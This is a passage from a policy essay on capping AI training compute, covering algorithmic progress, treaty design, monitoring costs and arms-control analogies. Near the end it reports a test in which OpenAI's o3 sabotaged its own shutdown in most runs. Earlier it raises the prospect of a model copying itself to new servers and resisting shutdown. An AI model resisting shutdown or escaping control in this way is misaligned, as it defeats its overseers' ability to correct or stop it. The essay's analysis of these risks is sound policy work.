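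Under a cap, developers could still distil the strong models that already existed, so the cap might erode quickly up to the level of the best of those models. It might erode more slowly beyond that level, because there would be no stronger model to distil.

### What OpenAI's record adds

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

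This does not give a value for g, because a lower loss can come from more compute, better methods or both. Methods can also improve without lowering the loss, since a company may use them to reach the same loss with less compute. The record does show that capabilities can rise a great deal while pretraining loss barely changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

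The change in 2026 has several proposed explanations. Mowshowitz takes it as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating, though he reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. The steep fall would then be a one-time correction. Data from a single company cannot easily rule this out.

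A treaty that lowers its cap by the same factor every year is poorly suited to progress that comes in bursts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. A schedule based on earlier years would then lower the cap too slowly.

### Gains without more training

A cap on training compute also does not cover improvements that need no new training run. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds. People can run a model for longer or let it make more attempts. They can give it tools, better instructions and software that coordinates several copies. They can also combine it with assets that its developer never had, such as classified data.

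Longer running time can partly make up for a weaker model. A small open model from the Qwen family performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a new method for running longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while it worked.

Tools can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger to create Big Sleep, which became the first AI agent of its type to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Setups like this take far less compute than pretraining, and once people know how to build one, the design can spread freely.

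Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the time companies began using more compute to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them. It found no acceleration on one test that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because companies had not trained their models for these conditions, but it also fits the idea that some recent gains depend on how people run a model.

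The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing models, so capabilities could keep rising even if nobody trained a new one, because people could run those models for longer or give them tools. Running a model for longer takes more chips, so a ceiling on total compute would limit it, though a cap on each training run would not. Tools need hardly any chips, but a stronger model often gets more out of complicated tools, so a cap on training would probably slow this kind of progress too.

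### Could research speed up on fixed hardware?

The formula for lowering the cap assumes that methods improve at a steady rate. If AI systems take over AI research, that rate could rise. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Copies of it could then look for better algorithms without a training run large enough to exceed the cap.

The research group Forethought studies whether this could produce a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a nearly fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that in many models the answer depends on one number:

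r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Once AI does the research, better algorithms increase the research input, but ideas also become harder to find, and r measures which effect is stronger. In the simplest version of the model, if r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 30 per cent less time than the one before. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the acceleration fades.

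According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1. Some are based on algorithms improving threefold a year, which Davidson and Daniel Eth consider too low. A faster rate would raise r.

One objection is that estimates of r come from years when companies kept training larger models, so they include gains that depend on scale and would not continue on fixed hardware. Davidson accepts this, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure progress over periods too short for training runs to grow much.

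He illustrates this with a hypothetical company that trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

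But even this correction could change the prediction from an explosion to a fizzle, because r is so close to the threshold. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, so going from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces r by about a quarter, which would turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson wants companies to publish the measurements that would help settle the question.

Another objection is that researchers may not be able to work well in parallel. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an article by the economist Phil Trammell, who thinks models of an intelligence explosion should include the technology for parallel work as a parameter. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a million artificial researchers may finish only a little sooner than a thousand.

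Automated researchers might get around both problems, for example by learning more from small experiments. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed fewer than eight H100s. Progress on fixed hardware is therefore unlikely to stop completely, but this does not show that it would accelerate. Governments that lowered a cap at the historical rate would in effect be relying on r being below 1.

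### When hardware grows during a pause

A pause can become less stable even if nobody improves an algorithm, because countries may keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that stop research on AI capabilities but keep building data centres. If the follower secretly resumes its research, the response window is the time the leader has to find out and restart its own before the follower overtakes it.

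A follower that cheats later starts with more chips, so it needs less time to catch up with the leader, even though the gap in capability stays the same. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute for research doubles the speed of research. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to absorb as it gets closer.

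For the agreement to work, monitoring has to be strong enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept. With w as the response window in months and m as the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, the example requires:

0.383 ÷ w ≤ m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27

The 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. The 1.5 is what each country gains from a pause compared with a race, and the 27 is what it loses for each unit of m. The right side is 1.5/27, or 0.0556, so the window must be at least 6.89 months.

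| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

It takes 18.9 months for the window to reach 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than they gain from the agreement. The time Iran needed to build a bomb would have shrunk similarly under the 2015 deal as its permitted centrifuges improved.

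The date is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, or if compute doubles every three months, the limit is 10.9 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the two could not reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and could last 25.5 months.

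In this model, cheating can also count as deterred even when it would probably succeed. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time. That is enough to leave a cheater worse off on average, but a government might not accept a 68 per cent chance that a rival's cheating would succeed.

Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it, although in his example the leader would restart after 36 months and still reach the most advanced level first. With the much higher risks of catastrophe in the scenario behind his model, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a renewed race would be so dangerous that the leader's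 threat to restart is not credible.

The more reliable result is that hardware growth shortens the window, which holds in every variation of Gan's model that has a window. In his model, freezing hardware would keep the window from closing, and slowing its growth would make the window last longer. This is a reason to limit total compute or chip production even when a treaty already restricts training.

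### Lowering the cap, restricting research or revising the terms

The most direct remedy is to lower the cap. SALT II's ceiling also fell, but by only 6 per cent. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a compute cap would have to fall by two-thirds annually to keep pace. Each reduction would also let smaller clusters exceed the cap. Ten H100s can perform 10²² operations in the time that 1,000 need for 10²⁴. Barnett expects compute limits to become infeasible eventually if algorithms keep improving, for instance when one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

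Restrictions on research would slow algorithmic improvement. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher speculatively estimates that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If research fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, annual improvement would drop from tenfold to 1.26-fold, and the cap would need a hundredfold cut after 20 years instead of two.

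Progress may not slow that much, because the last researchers added to a field often contribute less than the first. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research effort, as it is for compute in Gan's example, cutting effort to a tenth would still leave progress at almost a third of its original pace. The cap would then have to be lowered by the same amount after about six years. Either delay would be valuable, but research is much harder to monitor than chips.

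Pachocki suggests that companies agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on loss would automatically account for better pretraining methods, much as START I's attributed warheads accounted for multiple warheads on a single missile, which a count of launchers had missed.

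A limit on loss would not account for post-training, however. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage more reinforcement learning, which is hard to align, and that companies would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Mowshowitz adds that different companies' losses are hard to compare because their test data differ and their models divide up text differently.

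Any of these limits would need regular revision. Finke's proposed five-year compute limit would be too long if the cap stayed fixed, because the effective compute of a run at the cap could grow 240-fold if algorithms improved threefold a year, and 100,000-fold if they improved tenfold. With tenfold yearly progress and a review every six months, the cap would be about three times too loose just before each review. Negotiators could allow for this by setting it three times lower at the start.

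The parties would also have to decide what happens when they cannot agree on a new figure. If the old cap stays in force, any delay effectively loosens it as algorithms improve. If the cap drops automatically unless both sides vote to keep it, a delay tightens it. The escalator clauses in the naval treaties worked in the opposite direction from an automatic cut, by letting the parties exceed a limit.

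To choose a new compute cap, the parties would need a shared estimate of algorithmic progress. Davidson's method of testing new algorithms with the previous year's compute would be a reasonable start, but companies would have to reveal valuable secrets, and the test would miss any method they kept hidden.

The monitoring rules would also need to change on a schedule. In Gan's example, a system that takes ten months to detect cheating is good enough when the pause begins. A year later, a secret programme could overtake the leader in 8.6 months, before the system detected it. He suggests that a longer agreement could require faster detection over time or set an earlier date for research to resume.

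## Where else does the comparison with weapons fail?

AI is harder to measure than battleships and missiles, and its methods improve faster, but it also differs from them in other ways. Developers can copy a trained model like any other file. Private companies own most AI chips and earn money from them by serving ordinary customers. A lead in AI might also be permanent. Critics further object that AI has no unit like the ton and that a treaty would reward whoever broke it. Not all of these objections apply to every kind of cap.

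| Objection | Caps it counts against |
|---|---|
| Nobody can prove that a model is gone | Capability caps most |
| Limits would cost a great deal of business | Every cap, and a limit on chip production most |
| A lead might be permanent | Every cap |
| Companies own the chips and models | Every cap, with an extra legal problem for research caps |
| AI has no unit like the ton | Capability caps and research caps |
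| Violators gain over those who comply | Every cap, and a complete halt most |

### Scrapping a ship and deleting a model

A government could delete every copy of a dangerous AI model and still be unable to prove it to a rival. By contrast, when a navy scrapped a battleship, its rivals could see that the ship was gone, and building another took years. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched crews destroy the banned missiles. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, are much harder to get rid of. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers spread the model across many chips and save it at intervals. Even tamper-proof logs might miss a copy, since someone could recover the weights from physical signals that the chips give off.

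The nearest parallel in arms control to a hidden copy of a model is the stored warhead, which neither the United States nor Russia has let the other's inspectors count. But the hidden stock of warheads is limited because each contains material that takes a large industrial plant to make, whereas one hidden copy of a model can become thousands.

A hidden copy also needs little hardware. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a 1-terabyte model, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep that many without declaring them. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down, governments would have only desperate options. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses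 or shutting down the global internet, and he doubts that even these would be sure to work.

He concludes that governments should limit training rather than wait to control the finished model. He lists fifteen ways they could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model, but considers refusals to allow inspection reversible.

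Nobody could undo a violation of a capability cap that relies on testing finished models, which is a strong argument against such a cap. A compute cap avoids this problem, but its ceiling has to leave a wide margin for error, so it would also forbid many harmless models.

The argument also holds only if no dangerous model exists yet. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a harmful successor, which would include a system that automates much of AI research. Companies are racing to build such a system. If they succeed before governments agree on a treaty, a limit on training alone will come too late.

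### The cost to business

The 1922 limits saved money for governments that wanted to spend less on battleships, but countries that limited AI would give up income. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and finds that AI's military and economic value reinforce each other, whereas there was little economic reason to build nuclear weapons.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) makes a similar comparison with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke. The ratio of 400 is misleading because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company's shares. Scher guesses that the AI industry is roughly thirty times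 larger than the market for those chemicals.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would reduce those costs by allowing the use of existing AI models and narrow applications. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which barred most of its members from having nuclear weapons but promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

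Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. This is a good reason to be careful about offering AI technology as a reward for joining a treaty, but it does not show that a cap would fail.

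Monitoring would be cheap by comparison. According to the summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion. Kokotajlo's team also expects the economy to grow by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, during the slowdown it recommends. If that is right, countries could slow AI down and still become much richer, but the forecast is very speculative because it assumes that AI takes over nearly all paid work.

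The type of cap affects the cost. A cap on each training run leaves existing chips free to serve customers, so the main loss is future improvements. A limit on chip production would also leave fewer chips for customers. Any cap will probably become more expensive over time, because more businesses will depend on AI and, as Barnett notes, investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

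### What if a lead lasts?

By the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gained much from a few more missiles. Daley argues that some nuclear agreements rested partly on this parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race might offer no such basis for restraint. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the United States tried to lock in its clear lead in the 1940s and 1950s by building more weapons, and changed its policy as the gap narrowed.

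Finke estimates that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The advantage this gives depends on the speed of progress. If some measure of capability doubled every seven months, the leader would be twice as capable as the follower. If AI systems took over the research and capability doubled every month, the same lead would make it 128 times as capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that such a lead could become permanent, and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

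If a lead is only temporary, a country that slows down or whose rival cheats can catch up later. Both sides could then gain from avoiding a race, as they did with missiles. Daley thinks they might at least agree to declare large training runs in advance. This would make surprises less likely and reduce the need for emergency programmes. He considers it a weaker bargain than a capability cap, but still useful.

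If a lead lasts, the leader would give up a permanent advantage by accepting a limit. Daley expects that the leader would not even agree to monitoring, though the follower might welcome it. The terms of a cap would also be very hard to settle. A freeze at current levels would preserve the gap, and the follower might reject it as Brezhnev rejected Kissinger's MIRV proposal in 1973. A cap that let the follower catch up would eliminate the lead, which the leader would most want to keep.

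Scher replies that superintelligence would not give its builder an advantage, because a system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including its builder. A government that believed this would have a good reason to stop, whatever its rivals did. But the reply applies only to AI that its makers fail to align with their goals. Scher and colleagues accept that an aligned superintelligence might give its owner unrivalled power, so a government that trusted its engineers would still want to build it first.

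Kokotajlo proposes giving up the lead. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research so that others could catch up, and no country would be far enough ahead to dominate. A METR researcher who likes the idea concedes in Planned Obsolescence that it would essentially wipe out the companies' very valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up a huge part of its lead over China.

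Threats of attack might also create the vulnerability that the leading country lacks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each country can attack the other's AI infrastructure and so deters it from seeking dominance. A leader that could not safely finish its project would lose less by signing a treaty. The threat works only if the follower can find the project and damage it in time, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

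Governments do not know whether a lead would last, and this uncertainty may make an agreement easier to reach. Daley thinks an agreement on warning is most plausible when neither side can be sure. A government that expects its lead to shrink also has a reason to negotiate while still ahead.

### Private owners

Governments owned the battleships and missiles they limited, but companies own most AI chips and nearly all the leading models. Shaw, Herzog and Potter write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Daley points out that laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would have to carry out much of any treaty, and that each has its own secrets and incentives.

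Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against limits, partly because their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI. But Goldstein reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Anthropic is urging its rivals to pursue AI arms control.

Plan A leaves each government to regulate its own companies while other countries verify the results. Governments have the power to do this. Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from public release. Arms control has also covered private property. Soviet inspectors spent thirteen years at a Utah missile plant owned by the American company Hercules, and the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to commercial chemical plants. Private ownership makes a cap harder to negotiate and enforce, but it is probably the least serious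 of these differences.

Research caps face a particular problem in the United States, where the First Amendment protects free speech. Scher says that the courts have never settled whether the government may make nuclear research secret by default. The main case concerned a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, and it was dismissed after only a district court had ruled. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question, while a compute cap would mostly regulate machines.

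### Is there an equivalent of naval tonnage?

The free-market R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published in early May 2026, supports talks but opposes any binding agreement on AI, on the grounds that there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage" for it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing the following week, on 14 May. They agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

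The main proposals count chips and operations, so they avoid the problem R Street identifies, that the number of parameters in a model (its adjustable numbers) is a poor guide to what it can do. Tonnage was also an imperfect unit. Diplomats had to define it, and several navies falsified their figures. Chips are in some ways easier to count, and Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that owners could declare. Even so, 1 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips is about 200,000, enough for a large secret project if one government gathered them.

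R Street also says that a research programme looks the same whether it complies with a treaty or violates it. This is a much better objection to a research cap, since Scher himself is unsure how well countries could verify one.

Dodge and Hochberg call the whole approach a "category error". They argue that counting and capping suits weapons, but AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over what produces it, such as chips, factories, engineers and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, and the authors edited it.

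The example is a good objection to limits on how people use AI. It also applies to capability caps, because the same skill can be both useful and dangerous. It is a weaker objection to a compute cap, which would apply to large general-purpose training runs whatever the finished model was for.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny advanced chips to China through export controls. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, also favours pressure through export controls, alongside a narrow dialogue. But export controls require officials to count chips and track where they go, which Dodge and Hochberg consider impossible under a treaty. They also acknowledge that the present controls leak. At least eleven Chinese organisations have tried to use restricted chips through cloud services, so knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. If governments could reduce the leaks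 enough for export controls to work, they could probably count chips well enough for a treaty. The real advantage of export controls over a treaty is that they do not need China's consent.

The two camps also disagree about the danger. Dodge and Hochberg mainly fear that China will have the best AI, so they want the United States to go as fast as possible. Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence no matter who builds it, and export controls would not stop an American company from building it. Similar evidence leads them to different policies. Dodge and Hochberg cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow it. They see this as a reason to control who gets such models, while Scher and colleagues see similar misbehaviour as a reason not to build stronger ones yet.

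### Does a treaty reward violators?

R Street argues that binding limits favour whoever is willing to abandon them openly, as Japan did with the naval treaties, or violate them in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an AI treaty and cheat, while American courts hold American companies to it. They also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. Other governments knew about those violations but did not punish them, so better monitoring would not have helped.

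Cheating could bring a greater advantage with AI than it did with ships, because a lasting lead would put the cheater beyond punishment. Finke assumes that the parties could not shut down one another's AI, so their main reason to comply would be their reputation, which is a weak deterrent when cheating could bring a permanent lead.

Kokotajlo's team replies that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the public ones. This is plausible under Plan A, where the public projects keep advancing until the mid-2030s. But under a complete halt, developers who comply stop advancing, and even a slow secret project would eventually pass them. A halt therefore depends more than Plan A does on detection and enforcement. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the violator's project. Their precedents are the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and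 the 2025 air strikes. However, a threat to bomb data centres is much less credible against China or the United States than against Iran.

A treaty could also make matters worse if it collapsed, because countries might have far more chips when the race resumed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. If a race is already 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, making it faster adds little risk, but if the risk is 10 per cent and a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could cause one. This objection applies only to caps that let the stock of chips grow, and it is why Plan A includes a way to destroy the new chips.

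### What inspectors have learned

Scher and colleagues say that precedents show only that states can adopt such measures, not that they will work for AI. The precedents are most detailed on inspection. In June 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre published a study of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari ask what inspections an AI treaty would need, leaving aside whether the United States and China would sign one.

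The researchers found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA, for example, keeps cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and a network of 337 facilities monitors the world for nuclear tests. The researchers propose monitoring AI similarly, using continuous data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. They would model the new inspectorate on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has experience working with private industry.

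They also want unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments hesitate to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. This would avoid a weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have never demanded a challenge inspection. But automatic inspections would need sensors that give far fewer false alarms than Kimpson's power-supply method.

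Andersson Sundén and colleagues recognise that AI inspectors would have a harder job than chemical weapons inspectors. Sarin has no civilian use, so inspectors only have to detect it, while an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A compute cap would avoid most of those judgements. The inspection rules would still need constant revision, because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work.

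Staffing an inspectorate would be difficult too. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 300 inspectors $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, a small sum for the AI industry but a large one for an international inspectorate.
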